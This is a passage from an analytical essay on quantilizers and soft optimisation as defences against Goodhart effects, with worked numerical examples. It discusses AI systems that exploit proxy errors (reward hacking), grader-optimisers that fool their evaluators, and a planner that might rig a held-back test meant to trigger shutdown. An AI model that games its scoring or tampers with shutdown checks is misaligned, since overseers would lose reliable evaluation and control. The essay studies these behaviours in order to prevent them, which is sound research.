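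| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 1%, otherwise little different |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the maximiser on true reward in all three environments. Carey's abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but against imitation the results support this only in Hopper. The paper is also inconsistent about the settings. The methods section gives a range for q from 12.5% to 50%, while the results cover 50%, 25%, 10% and 1%, each with five training runs. The results must be the correct version, because the one clear success against imitation was at 1%. (The two contributors' shares of the Hopper demonstrations also add up to 3,735, not 3,835.)

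The theory did not predict where quantilizers would do well. Only Video Pinball met the condition for a guarantee, because its unstated penalty can never be positive, but quantilizers did worse than imitation there. In Hopper, which has no guarantee, people whose robots leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so ranking by the proxy picked out good demonstrations. Carey notes that the theorems assume exact access to the base distribution and exact sampling from its best part. The experiments used only a sample of demonstrations and a network that copied them imperfectly. At q = 1%, that network learned from about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

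### Later tests of the same procedure

Researchers in reinforcement learning use nearly the same procedure under other names. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced "percentile behavior cloning" as a baseline for a more complex method. It copies the best 10%, 25% or 40% of recorded behaviour. These researchers rank the recordings by true reward, so their experiments show how much selection can improve on imitation, but not how well a quantilizer works with a faulty proxy.

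The improvement can be large. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, copied the best 10% of recordings in nine datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running. The average score was 78.2, compared with 38.7 for copying everything. Most of the gain came from data of mixed quality. In the three datasets that combined recordings from many stages of a system's training, the average rose from 14.6 to 69.4. In the three from a single half-trained system, it rose only from 53.9 to 60.8, and selection made the result slightly worse in one of them. A quantilizer needs a base distribution that contains enough good plans to make selection worthwhile.

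Copying only the best recordings brought no gain in tests on a physical robot arm. In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022), most of the recordings were good, and in all six comparisons, copying the best 50% to 90% gave a lower average score than copying everything. The differences were smaller than the variation in the scores, so they may be due to chance. But a real drop in scores would not be surprising. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) points out that this kind of copying discards every recording outside the chosen fraction, even those with useful information about how to act. Discarding data may also explain Carey's results in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

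*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, rejects quantilizers as a practical safeguard because they restrict a system's planning in every situation, so the loss of performance would be too great for the safety they provide. The results of Omori and colleagues show that the size of this loss depends on which method they are compared with. Where reward arrived only at the end of each attempt, copying the best 10% easily beat Conservative Q-Learning, a standard method for learning high-reward behaviour from recordings, which averaged 40.8. Choosing the fraction is still a practical obstacle. *Decision Transformer* describes percentile cloning as unrealistic because the best percentage could be found only by trying several and measuring the true reward of each, which people with only a proxy cannot do.

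## Matching the amount of optimisation to the reliability of the proxy

Taylor and Gillen both give a way to calculate q from a bound on how wrong the proxy is about ordinary plans, without measuring true results for several values of q.

### The best q for a known average error

In 2016 Taylor considered a proxy whose score differs from the true value by at most k on average over the base distribution. Nobody knows which plans the errors affect, so a cautious builder judges each rule for choosing plans by the lowest expected true value it could have under that bound. In the worst case, all of the error falls on the plans whose probability the rule raises most, and the loss reaches the limit of k/q. Quantilizers have the highest expected proxy score of any rule with that limit, so the best worst-case choice is always a quantilizer. Its guaranteed value is

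(expected proxy score of the best fraction q) − k/q

Taylor also lets the system do nothing, which is worth 0. It should act only if the guaranteed value is above that.

In the example of the 1,000 plans, the proxy overrates the exploit by 21 and is right about everything else, so k is 0.021. The guaranteed value for the best n plans is the sum of their scores minus 21, all divided by n. For a single plan, this is −20. Each further plan spreads the 21 points of possible error more thinly, and the guaranteed value rises as long as the next plan's score is higher than the guarantee so far. It peaks at about 205 plans, where the next plan's score and the guaranteed value are both about 0.795.

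When proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed value is

1 − q/2 − k/q

This guaranteed value is largest when its slope, −1/2 + k/q², is zero, which gives q = √(2k) and a maximum of 1 − √(2k). With k = 0.021, q is 20.5%. The best of the values tried earlier for these plans was 20%, with an expected true value of 0.80. The guarantee is almost equal to the quantilizer's expected true value because the exploit ranks first and produces the worst case.

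| Average error k | Best q | Bits at the cut-off | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.021 | 20% | 2.3 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 4.5% | 4.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.00005 | 1% | 6.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.999 |

Because of the square root, each additional bit of optimisation requires a proxy four times as accurate. For the last row, the errors in all 1,000 plans could total at most 0.0005.

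The square root comes from the even spread of scores. If scores instead follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, a few plans score far above the rest. The best fraction q has an average score of 1 + ln(1/q), and the best choice is q = k. An error of 0.021 would justify keeping only the best 2.1% of plans, and an additional bit of optimisation would require a proxy only twice as accurate. When the best plans score much higher than the others, it is worth accepting more risk from the proxy's errors to reach them.

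### Gillen's derivation

Gillen wrote *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* without knowing of Taylor's proof, and came across it a few days before publishing. His seven-step version replaces the single proxy score with a range of possible values for each plan.

1. A true utility function gives every plan a value between 0 and 1. (The exploit worth −20 fits only if the scale is stretched, which squeezes all the ordinary plans between 0.95 and 1.)

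2. The system has a fixed probability distribution φ over utility functions, which it might have learned from examples that people labelled. For any one plan, φ gives a probability density over that plan's value, much as a weather forecast gives a range of temperatures. Suppose that for every plan φ puts 90% of the probability in a band 0.1 wide and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining values. The density is then 9 inside the band and 1/9 outside it.

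3. People know a bound B on the average log loss of φ over ordinary plans:

   average over γ of −log φ(true value of the plan) ≤ B

Log loss is low when φ assigned a high density to the true value. In the example, it is −2.2 when a plan's true value lies inside the band and +2.2 when it lies outside.

4. The system chooses plans with probabilities proportional to γ(a) × L(a), where L is some weighting of the plans. Gillen defines q for any such rule as the average of L over γ divided by the highest L. A quantilizer has L = 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it, so q is the fraction it keeps, as before. If L is the proxy score itself, and the scores run evenly from 0 to 1, then q is 0.5 ÷ 1, or 50%.

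5. As with quantilizers, the rule can multiply the average of any cost that is never negative by at most 1/q. Gillen applies this to the log loss, plus an offset C to keep it from going below zero:

   average log loss of the chosen plans + C ≤ (B + C) ÷ q

6. This inequality excludes some utility functions. Those that satisfy it form the set G, the candidates for the true one. G becomes larger as q falls.

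7. The system uses the rule whose expected value is highest under the worst utility function in G. A lower q lets the system concentrate on plans that look better but also admits worse utility functions, and the best rule balances the two.

Suppose people check 1,000 randomly drawn plans and find every true value inside its band. They can then be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of ordinary plans are outside their bands. For a 10% quantilizer, step 5 limits the share of chosen plans outside their bands to 3%. In the worst case, those plans are worth 0 and the rest are at the bottom of their bands, so the expected value is about 0.87. At q = 1%, up to 30% of the chosen plans could be outside their bands, and when q is below 0.3% there is no limit. To limit the share to 1% at q = 1%, people would have to check about 30,000 plans.

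Gillen describes bounds of this kind as "reasonably easy to get", either from a set of plans kept out of training or from theory. The theoretical bounds can be very loose. He cites one that limits a handwritten-digit classifier's error to about 16%, when its estimated error is 1.8%. For the toy examples in the post, he made up a bound more than ten times the actual expected loss. A sample of checked plans can easily miss the exploit, and anyone who then assumes the average error is zero, without adding a margin, will conclude that maximising is safe. Neither kind of bound helps with situations that never occur under γ, and Gillen lists this among the most important open problems.

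### The sign of the offset

As printed, C is the lowest possible value of −log φ, which cannot be right because the proof does not work with negative costs. A probability density over values between 0 and 1 has to reach at least 1 somewhere, so C is never above zero and adding it can only lower costs. In the example, C is −2.2, so a plan inside the band would cost −4.4 and a plan outside it would cost 0.

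The proof needs the opposite sign, which makes C the logarithm of the highest density. In the example, C is then +2.2 and the costs are 0 and 4.4. Gillen evidently intended this, because his list of desired improvements refers to "adding the modal log density", meaning the logarithm of φ at its peak. With the sign corrected, the other steps hold.

According to the same list, the offset loosens the bound a lot when φ is confident. Suppose φ's density peaks at 1,000 for one plan and at 9 for all the others. A single offset for all plans then has to be 6.9, so every other plan has a cost of at least 4.7 even when φ is right about it. At q = 10% the bound on the average cost is at least 47, but no plan in the example can have a cost above 9.1, so the bound excludes nothing.

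This particular problem goes away if each plan gets its own offset, equal to the logarithm of φ's peak for that plan. The proof requires only that no cost is negative, and the right-hand side becomes (B + the average offset over ordinary plans) ÷ q. The bound is still somewhat loose even if φ is perfectly calibrated. If φ's density for each plan is a bell curve, a plan's cost is half the squared distance, in standard deviations, between its true value and the curve's centre. This cost averages 0.5 over ordinary plans. For the chosen plans, the root-mean-square distance could be as large as 1/√q standard deviations, which is about 3 at q = 10% and 10 at q = 1%.

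### When the best rule skips the top plans

In some of the graphs in Gillen's post, his optimal rule leaves out the highest-scoring plans, which a plain quantilizer always includes. The rules differ because the two bounds treat uncertainty differently. Under Taylor's bound, overrating a plan by 0.5 uses up the same share of the permitted error for every plan. Under a bound on log loss, it uses up very little if φ gave a wide range for that plan, and a great deal if φ gave a narrow one. In the worst case, the large errors are therefore in the plans for which φ gave the widest ranges.

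Suppose that φ's estimates for 1,000 plans run evenly from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for most plans but 0.5 for the top ten. Drop the restriction to values between 0 and 1, and give each plan its own offset. At q = 20%:

| Plans in the draw | Average estimate | Worst-case loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1 to 200 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Ranks 11 to 210 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.85 |

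In the worst case for the first draw, the top ten plans are worth about −3.9 each. Leaving them out lowers the average estimate by 0.01 and raises the guaranteed value by 0.2.

A commenter on the post used the same argument that proves quantilizers optimal to work out that the best rule gives each plan either its full probability limit, γ(a) ÷ q, or zero, except for any plan at the boundary between the two groups. Gillen agreed, adding that the relevant score is a plan's worst-case value. The rule works like a quantilizer that ranks plans by worst-case value instead of by the proxy, except that the worst-case values depend on which plans the rule includes. If the top plans' worst-case values stay above those at the lower cut-off, the result is an ordinary quantilizer.

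This protects against the exploit only if φ gives it a wide range. Gillen thinks this is achievable, because a model of uncertainty can be much simpler than a model of human values. It might give wider ranges to outcomes that are further from its training data. But the model has to measure that distance in a way that picks out the dangerous plans, and it could miss a lamp that is too heavy for its fittings if the lamp resembles ordinary ones in every feature recorded in the data.

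In May 2023 someone asked on LessWrong, in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, why a quantilizer should not draw from the 90th to the 99th percentile, or just take the action at the 99th. Gillen answered that always taking one action departs much further from the base distribution than choosing from a spread of actions, so knowledge about average errors guarantees less about it. He found this explanation unsatisfying because it assumes the worst case, and he asked for alternatives. Another reader thought that cutting off the top was fine for tasks like stacking blocks, where an action at the 99th percentile is good enough and most of the danger lies above it. Curing cancer, in contrast, calls for behaviour that ordinary plans rarely contain.

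As in the Bayesian objection, people who know the exact distributions of true value and error can choose the score with the highest expected true value. A team that Gillen led at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, tried this in *AISC team report* (2023). In one example, the errors follow a bell curve whose width varies greatly from plan to plan, and plans with scores close to the average are much better than those with the highest scores. In another, called "Goodhart's rollercoaster", the errors come from three sources with different averages. The expected true value rises and falls several times as the score increases, so the plans to avoid lie in the middle of the range as well as at the top. Gillen warned that such calculations can be quite sensitive to small mistakes about the distributions, particularly that of true value.

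### Which worst case to prepare for

A regulariser is a penalty or limit that keeps a system's choices close to some default. Another commenter on Gillen's post objected that almost any regulariser is optimal for some worst-case problem, so deriving a method from a worst case gives little reason to use it. Capping optimisation is a common proposal, but the choice of regulariser should depend on the errors people expect in practice.

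The mathematical part of the objection is correct. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that the best policy under a convex penalty is also best for some worst-case reward, and that the choice of penalty determines how that reward may differ from the given one. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the permitted differences for KL divergence and a wider family of penalties.

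A system with a KL penalty chooses each plan with probability proportional to γ(a) × exp(β × score), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. In the 1,000-plan example, β = 10 gives an average proxy score of 0.90, the same as a 20% quantilizer. But the KL-penalised system picks the exploit one time in 100, compared with one time in 200 for the quantilizer, so its expected true value is 0.69, compared with the quantilizer's 0.80. It is still the better system when measured by KL divergence from γ, which is 1.3 nats for the KL-penalised system and 1.6 for the quantilizer.

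Quantilizers and KL penalties protect against different errors. Taylor's bound for quantilizers depends on the average error, so one plan overrated by 21 is as bad as 1,000 plans overrated by 0.021 each. The condition behind a KL penalty limits the average of exp(β × overestimate), which makes the single large error count for far more. The penalty therefore mostly does not protect against proxies with such errors. It suits a proxy that is slightly wrong about many plans, while a quantilizer suits one that may be very wrong about a few.

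Gillen accepted the objection and replied that the post's contribution was to identify the right worst-case problem, which is to get as much value as possible without selecting for the proxy's overestimates. He added that people can determine the bound without just guessing a number. This is an advantage over a penalty whose strength someone has to set by hand. His claim to have identified the right problem is less secure, because "the proxy is reliable on ordinary plans" can mean a small average error, a low log loss or something else, and each meaning leads to a different rule.

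The most recent relative of Gillen's approach uses correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under a reference policy, which has the role of γ. They train a system to do as well as possible under the worst true reward with that correlation. Measured in standard deviations of true reward, the guaranteed improvement over the reference policy is

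r × z − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²)

Here z is how many standard deviations the average proxy score has risen, and χ² is the average over γ of (P(a) ÷ γ(a) − 1)², which measures how unevenly the system reweights the plans.

For the 1,000 plans, r is only 0.36; without the exploit it would be 1. A 20% quantilizer has z = 1.39 and χ² = 4, so the formula gives −0.85, which does not guarantee that it does better than an ordinary plan. No quantilizer has a positive guarantee at that correlation, but drawing each plan with probability proportional to its score does. χ² then equals z², so the second term disappears and the guaranteed true value is 0.63. This is exactly the rule's expected true value, because the expected value of a rule that is linear in the score depends only on how true value varies with the score on average, which the correlation determines.

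In tests on five simulated tasks, including traffic control and managing a pandemic, the policies that Liu and colleagues trained had better worst-case results than those trained with an earlier method that penalises distance from the reference policy. But they acknowledge that there is currently no principled way to choose r. They tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which gave values from 0.3 to 0.9. Because r determines how cautious the system is, this method for now lacks the advantage that Gillen claimed for his own.

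### Stopping the search early

Knowledge about a proxy can also determine when to stop improving a policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule from the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. The paper represents each policy as a point in a many-dimensional space, with coordinates given by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A reward is a direction in that space, and a policy's expected reward is higher the further the policy lies in that direction. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces.

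Training starts inside the solid and moves straight in the proxy's direction. The true reward also rises if its direction is less than 90° from the proxy's. When the path reaches a face, it turns and follows that face, and it turns again at later faces. After each turn, the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance. Suppose the path now runs at an angle ω to the proxy's direction, and the true reward's direction could be up to θ from the proxy's on the other side. The true reward may then be falling if ω + θ is more than 90°, which is when the proxy's rate of increase is below sin θ times its full rate. Someone who knows θ can therefore watch only the proxy and stop when its rate drops below that level. If θ is 30°, that level is half the full rate.

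Karwowski and colleagues proved that, for a training method that gains less from each successive step, this stopping point gives the best worst-case result on the path. They ran 30,400 experiments in small simulated worlds such as grids and branching trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule, but never fell with the rule and a correct θ. However, using the rule lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the size and type of world. The rule stops as soon as any permitted true reward would start to fall, although most of the others would still be rising.

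The 1,000-plan example shows this loss. If training starts from equal probabilities for all plans, the cosine of θ is the correlation of 0.36, so θ is 69° and training stops when the proxy's rate drops to 93% of its full value. By then the system has dropped only the lowest-scoring 4% of plans, and its expected true value is 0.64. If training continued along the same path, expected true value would keep rising until the system had dropped about 65% of the plans, and would peak at 0.76.

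The average error (k = 0.021) and the angle (θ = 69°) both describe this proxy's reliability, but the first is enough to guarantee a value of 0.80 and the second only 0.64. People should therefore find out which kind of reliability they can establish before deciding how much to optimise. They could estimate θ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or by having experts judge the true reward directly, at some expense. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the estimate is too low, the true reward may fall as far as it would without the rule.

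### Holding back part of the goal

Gillen now states on his LessWrong profile that most of his writing from before mid-2023 does not represent his current views about how difficult alignment is. That includes the post on soft optimisation, so its optimism is not a reliable guide to his present opinion, though its mathematics is unaffected. The profile also lists a January 2024 post titled *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI*.

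In *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (January 2025), Gillen proposed a different use of knowledge about the goal. In machine learning, a model can fit its training examples in a way that fails on new ones, and researchers detect this by testing it on examples they held back. Gillen suggests holding back part of the goal in the same way. People describe what they want with many overlapping requirements, give some of them to the planner, and keep the rest as a test. For a request to bring coffee, the planner's goal might be hot coffee on the desk within five minutes, while the test might require no loud noises, normal energy use in the building, and no unusual spending.

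The test works because the planner's search inflates a plan's score only on the requirements it was given. The lamp factory's manager, whose target is in tons, would pick plan 8, but that plan would fail a held-back requirement that the lamps stay on the ceiling. Quantilizers make a system less likely to exploit the proxy's errors, without identifying any of them. This test instead lets the system search hard, then checks the resulting plan for signs that it exploits an error.

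People can spoil the test by rewriting the goal each time a plan fails until one passes, because this also selects plans for passing the test. If each bad plan has a 10% chance of passing by luck, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will pass. A planner that has information about the test is a more serious problem, since it may plan to pass the test as a step towards the goal.

Gillen's answer to the second problem is to give the system a conditional goal, which is to pursue the specification if it is correct and shut down otherwise. To check whether it is correct, the system simulates a planner that has only the original goal and no information about any test, then compares that planner's plan with the held-back requirements. The system should have an incentive to get an accurate result, because the result determines what its goal is. Gillen compares this to a patient who hopes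 for a negative medical test but would not tamper with it, because the patient needs the true result to decide what to do.

One commenter doubted that an agent with consistent preferences could have this attitude. If the agent prefers plan A to plan B when both pass, and values B and shutting down equally, it must prefer A to shutting down, so it has a reason to help A pass. The commenter also argued that patients value an accurate test because they care about their health, and that the system would need a similar reason to care whether its specification is correct. Gillen replied that the system is allowed to prefer one result, and that the conditional goal is designed so that the system benefits from true information about the specification.

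The reply holds only if the system treats the correctness of the specification as a settled fact that it can't influence, like a past event. Gillen acknowledges that expressing such a fact inside an advanced AI's model of the world could be very difficult. As a precaution, he suggests making shutdown worth more to the system than success, so that if it does rig the test, it will rig it to fail.

Another commenter pointed out that people often want solutions they did not expect, and that a test built from their expectations would reject those solutions along with the exploits. Gillen agreed that this would be a drawback if the held-back requirements went beyond what people really want. For example, his own list for the coffee includes a requirement that the kettle in the kitchen boil the water, which would rule out a good cup from the café next door.

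## Why the argument is hard to follow

Six days after Gillen published *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, LessWrong users were discussing whether readers should be able to rate posts for clarity. In that thread, *Feature suggestion add a clarity score to posts*, one user named Gillen's post as one they did not understand. They guessed that they might understand it well enough to agree or disagree after a year of sharing a room with a very patient author. The thread also contains a useful distinction between muddled writing and writing that is only obscure. Gillen's post is mostly obscure, apart from the wrong sign on the offset. Readers get lost at a few particular steps, and some of them left a record of where they went wrong.

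### What gets bigger

The post's diagrams order policies along the horizontal axis by expected proxy value. A maximiser takes the policy at the far right, and a 40% quantilizer may take any policy in the top 40%. The range of policies the system might choose therefore visibly widens as the system becomes softer. A reader who has just seen the word "target" in the title will probably assume that this range is the target, and so think the title recommends bad aim.

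The "value target" in the title is the set of specifications that lead to acceptable results. The wider range of plans only serves to enlarge that set.

### Why the system draws lots

People expect an intelligent system to choose deliberately, so choosing at random looks careless. Alex Altair raised this point as part of a question in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, and a reader of another introduction to quantilizers asked why the system should not always take the option at the 95th percentile.

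In the example of the 1,000 plans, suppose people know only that the proxy's overestimates add up to 21 points. A system that always takes the plan at the 99th percentile gets about 0.99 if the error is somewhere else and about −20 if it is on that plan, so its guarantee is as bad as the maximiser's. A system that draws at random from the best 205 plans loses at most about 0.1 on average, wherever the error is, because it is unlikely to pick any particular plan.

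If the error were equally likely to affect any plan, the fixed choice would lose only 0.021 on average, and choosing at random would gain nothing. Randomness protects against errors that happen to fall on the plan the fixed rule picks. It also matters when many systems use the same rule. If a thousand factories all take the plan at the 99th percentile and that plan is the exploit, all of them fail, whereas only about five fail if each draws separately from the best 205 plans.

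Gillen opens by promising to "solve Goodhart's Curse", which encourages readers to expect more than this. One commenter replied that the method limits the damage without solving the problem, and Gillen agreed that it still slightly favours overrated policies.

### The best 1% of what?

In a November 2021 post listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, the user itaibn0 argued that a quantilizer is, for practical purposes, a maximiser with a limit on output length. MIRI had already considered controlling AI systems by restricting their output and was generally dissatisfied with the idea, so itaibn0 concluded that quantilizers were a failure too.

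The argument compares a quantilizer that keeps the best 1/2ⁿ of strategies with a maximiser that can choose only strategies it can write down in n bits. The first half shows that the quantilizer does at least as well. If a random strategy has about a 1-in-2ⁿ chance of being equivalent to any given n-bit strategy, then the best n-bit strategy is common enough to fill the quantilizer's top fraction by itself. The quantilizer therefore always draws that strategy or one that scores at least as high.

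The second half shows that the maximiser can match the quantilizer's standard. A program can list random strategies in a fixed order. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the best 1/2ⁿ, so the first few times 2ⁿ entries almost certainly include one. Writing its position, m, takes only about n bits, so the maximiser can output "run this program and carry out strategy number m". Both halves allow a fixed number of extra bits for the program and the encoding.

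When a commenter asked which base distribution the argument assumed, itaibn0 answered that it needed only the 1-in-2ⁿ assumption. Random strategies might satisfy that assumption if some of them began by typing a short program into another computer and then switched themselves off, so that the rest of the strategy didn't matter.

Under that assumption, the probability of a plan depends on how short its description is. Suppose a harmful plan takes 5 bits to describe and has the highest proxy score. Its probability is about 1/32, which is more than 1%, so a 1% quantilizer always chooses it, and so does a maximiser limited to 5 bits. But if γ describes how people behave, and they would carry out this plan one time in a million, the 1% quantilizer chooses it one time in 10,000. The maximiser still chooses it every time, so the two systems are no longer equivalent.

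Another commenter gave a version of the equivalence that holds. Suppose people use a joystick to make a humanoid robot brew coffee, and succeed half the time. A 25% quantilizer based on their attempts is roughly equivalent to a model of those people combined with a superintelligent maximiser that can output only two bits, which is enough to pick one of four attempts by the model. The maximiser therefore cannot make any plan more than four times as likely as it was among the people's attempts.

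A value of q therefore implies nothing about safety until someone specifies γ. The equivalence is a good objection to quantilizers that draw from random strategies, but not to those that draw from human plans.

The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker raised the same issue in 2022, asking what the base distribution and the threshold should be, and whether any suitable threshold exists if all plans are equally likely. Gillen answers in an appendix that the base distribution should imitate humans, or at least contain policies whose outcomes people can evaluate, and that uncertainty about the goal determines the threshold. Gillen concedes that if all plans are equally likely, useful results would require a very good bound on the proxy's errors, which would be hard to get.

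### An unknown quantity inside the bound

Gillen's bound on the average log loss can look circular because it contains the true value of each plan. Nobody can compute that value, and if people could, they would not need a proxy. Turner and Baker similarly asked how anyone could set a quantile so that most of the plans drawn would lead to actual diamonds, their example of a goal.

Kitchen scales with a guaranteed accuracy of 5 grams work in a similar way. The guarantee refers to the true weight of the flour, which the cook never learns. If the display shows 200 grams, the cook knows the flour weighs between 195 and 205 grams, and can choose a recipe that works with either amount. The manufacturer can give the guarantee because someone tested the scales with standard weights.

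Gillen's method replaces the standard weights with a sample of checked plans. Like the cook, the system prepares for whatever the bound permits without calculating the true value. The bound is weaker than the cook's guarantee because it limits only the average error, and people can check only the outcomes they can evaluate.

### One symbol with two kinds of input

Gillen introduces a footnote by admitting that the notation is confusing. The symbol φ stands for a probability distribution over utility functions, so φ(V) takes a whole function, with a value for every plan, and returns a density. But φ(· | π) takes a single number, a possible value for the one plan π, and returns the density at that number. Gillen describes this second use as a vertical slice through the distribution. The footnote also gives two different ranges for true values, 0 to 1 at the start and 0 to infinity at the end.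 The argument uses the first range.

An example with two plans and two candidate functions makes the difference clear:

| Candidate function | Probability | Value of plan A | Value of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Second | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

φ assigns one half to each row, which is a whole function. For plan A alone, it assigns one half to a value of 0.2 and one half to 0.6. These single-plan slices omit the fact that A is good exactly when B is bad. Gillen's bound uses only the slices, so its worst case may combine a value of 0.2 for A with 0.1 for B, although neither candidate function does. This makes the method more pessimistic than φ itself.

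The word "proxy" also has two meanings. Gillen uses it for the whole distribution φ, while the diagrams rank policies by a single number, the expected value under φ.

### A fixed distribution and a worst case

Readers who know about value learning, in which a system infers what people want from evidence, tend to assume that φ is the system's current belief and will change as evidence arrives. The researcher Charlie Steiner read it this way in the comments on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, describing the proposal as a blueprint for an AI that believes "the human's utility function" is a real thing and becomes arbitrarily certain of having found it. Such a system could be dangerous. If it learns from human ratings, for instance, it might find that the best-rated plan deceives the raters.

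Gillen replied that φ stays fixed while the system is in use, so the system can't become more certain. Steiner withdrew the objection, saying it came from not reading thoroughly. Another reader, who had been discussing what happens with unlimited human feedback, also apologised after learning that φ is fixed.

The other half of the misreading is about φ, which the method uses to find a worst case because people don't completely trust φ. Gillen grants that if they did, it would be right to average over φ and pick the plan with the highest expected value, as a Bayesian system would. The post calls the result "optimal", which hides the worst case, and one commenter suggested "maximin" instead. Because φ is fixed, the system also learns nothing about people's values while it works. Teaching it more requires training a new φ and establishing a new bound.

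### Searching too hard, or wanting the score

Gillen also misread Turner and Baker, who had criticised a design in which one part of an AI, the actor, proposes plans and another part, the grader, scores them. If training succeeds, the actor's goal is to find plans with high grades. When the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the actor's goal is still high grades rather than diamonds, so a plan that tricks the grader serves that goal at least as well as one that produces diamonds.

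Turner illustrates this with a mother whose child is doing badly at school. She can make the child want to do whatever she would evaluate as hard work, or she can make the child want to work hard. Both children behave well at first. The first child then notices that plans involving time near the gym teacher get better evaluations, because the mother has a crush on him. Much later, when this child is much cleverer, it finds that writing certain scribbles on a blackboard would raise her evaluation to 10 million, from about 9. The second child has no reason to write the scribbles and keeps working hard.

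An early version of Gillen's post summarised this as advice against choosing plans by maximising a utility function, and objected that any useful agent must do something equivalent internally. Turner replied in the comments that having a grader is harmless, and that "grader-optimiser" applies only to a system whose main aim is a high grade. Someone who plans their free time cleverly in order to have fun is not a grader-optimiser. Someone who wants to find the most fun-seeming plan is one, and would accept a plan that only seemed fun. Gillen removed the paragraph and proposed instead that a grader-optimiser is a system with high optimisation power, and that the person planning for fun resembles a soft optimiser. Turner's final reply was that the distinction depends on what the system is trying to do, not on how closely it approaches the maximum.

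Gillen's argument applies whatever a system wants, because the plan it scores highest tends to be overrated. A person who sincerely wants fun and compares a thousand holidays will also tend to pick one they have overrated. Turner accepts that nobody can avoid this effect entirely. One correspondent imagined the hard-working child reading some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him work harder. Turner agreed that the child could make such a mistake.

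Turner thinks the important difference is between making such mistakes and seeking them out. A system that wants diamonds would end up with fewer of them if it fooled itself, so the smarter it gets, the more it will do to avoid being fooled. For example, it can predict that imagining a persuasive superintelligence would not lead to more diamonds, and so not imagine one. A system that wants high grades can get them by fooling the grader, and greater intelligence makes it better at that. Limiting how hard this system searches would still leave it searching for the wrong thing.

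Turner's sketch of a better agent shows where the two positions overlap. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing, asks a model for five changes, adopts the first that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. A critic asked why this was not grader-optimisation, since the suggested changes serve only to raise a score. Turner answered that a grader-optimiser would come up with plans such as studying the evaluator for weaknesses, and this agent would not.

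That claim is about which plans are available. In Gillen's mathematics, γ describes those plans and is fixed before anyone ranks them, whereas Turner describes an agent whose motives shape γ. If an actor that wants high grades fills a tenth of the 1,000 plans with exploits worth −20 each, a 10% quantilizer draws only exploits. Even a random draw from all 1,000 plans averages −1.55, so making the optimisation softer can't help. If a well-motivated agent instead lets only one exploit into every million plans, Taylor's formula gives a best q of 0.65%, compared with 20% before. That allows about five more bits of optimisation, with a guaranteed value of 0.99.

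So Gillen's guarantee holds only if the plans come from a source that has not itself been searching for high scores, a condition that Turner's argument brings out. Turner's sketch puts no limit on selection. If the agent's model ever suggests an overrated change and the agent doesn't notice the error, it adopts the change. Its motive then makes no difference, because an agent that wants diamonds sees the same score as one that wants high grades. Good motives help only when the system can recognise the error, while softness also protects against unrecognised errors if they are rare among the available plans.

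The researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether training could produce the right motive. People might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward an agent for them, or they might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks. The agent might later fill the universe with clear quartz. It would want quartz, so it would not be fooling itself. In Shah's version of the schoolchild example, the child comes to value challenges that require hard work, so he enrols in increasingly hard courses and his grades keep falling.

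Turner responds that values need not be perfect. One diamond fanatic might prefer pink stones and another white, and both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent. But even a maximiser can tolerate a difference this small, just as it can tolerate the proxy that was wrong by 0.1 on every plan. The quartz is more like the exploit, a single large overestimate. An agent's learned values are also a value specification and can contain either kind of error, so directly wanting the goal does not remove the need for a large value target.

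Turner says he is still somewhat confused about how to define a grader-optimiser exactly, and relies on examples. A measurement might be more useful than a definition. Researchers could record the plans a system comes up with before it ranks them, and measure what share get scores that are far too high. If that share grew as the system became more capable, it would suggest that the system was looking for errors in the scoring, as Turner fears, and a limit on selection would protect people less and less. If the share stayed small and steady, Gillen's limit would keep working.

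## Soft optimisation in language models

Most measurements of how selection by an imperfect score affects true value come from language models. For any prompt, a language model gives each possible response a probability, so the model can serve as the base distribution γ. The proxy often comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Its score for a response y is U(y). Developers commonly use this score in two ways, both forms of soft optimisation.

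### KL penalties and best-of-n sampling

One method trains the model to score well but penalises it for moving away from γ. Training looks for the distribution P over responses that maximises

(average of U under P) − β × (KL divergence of P from γ)

Here β is the weight of the penalty (the inverse of β in the earlier formula for a KL penalty), so a smaller β means harder optimisation. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, start from the known solution

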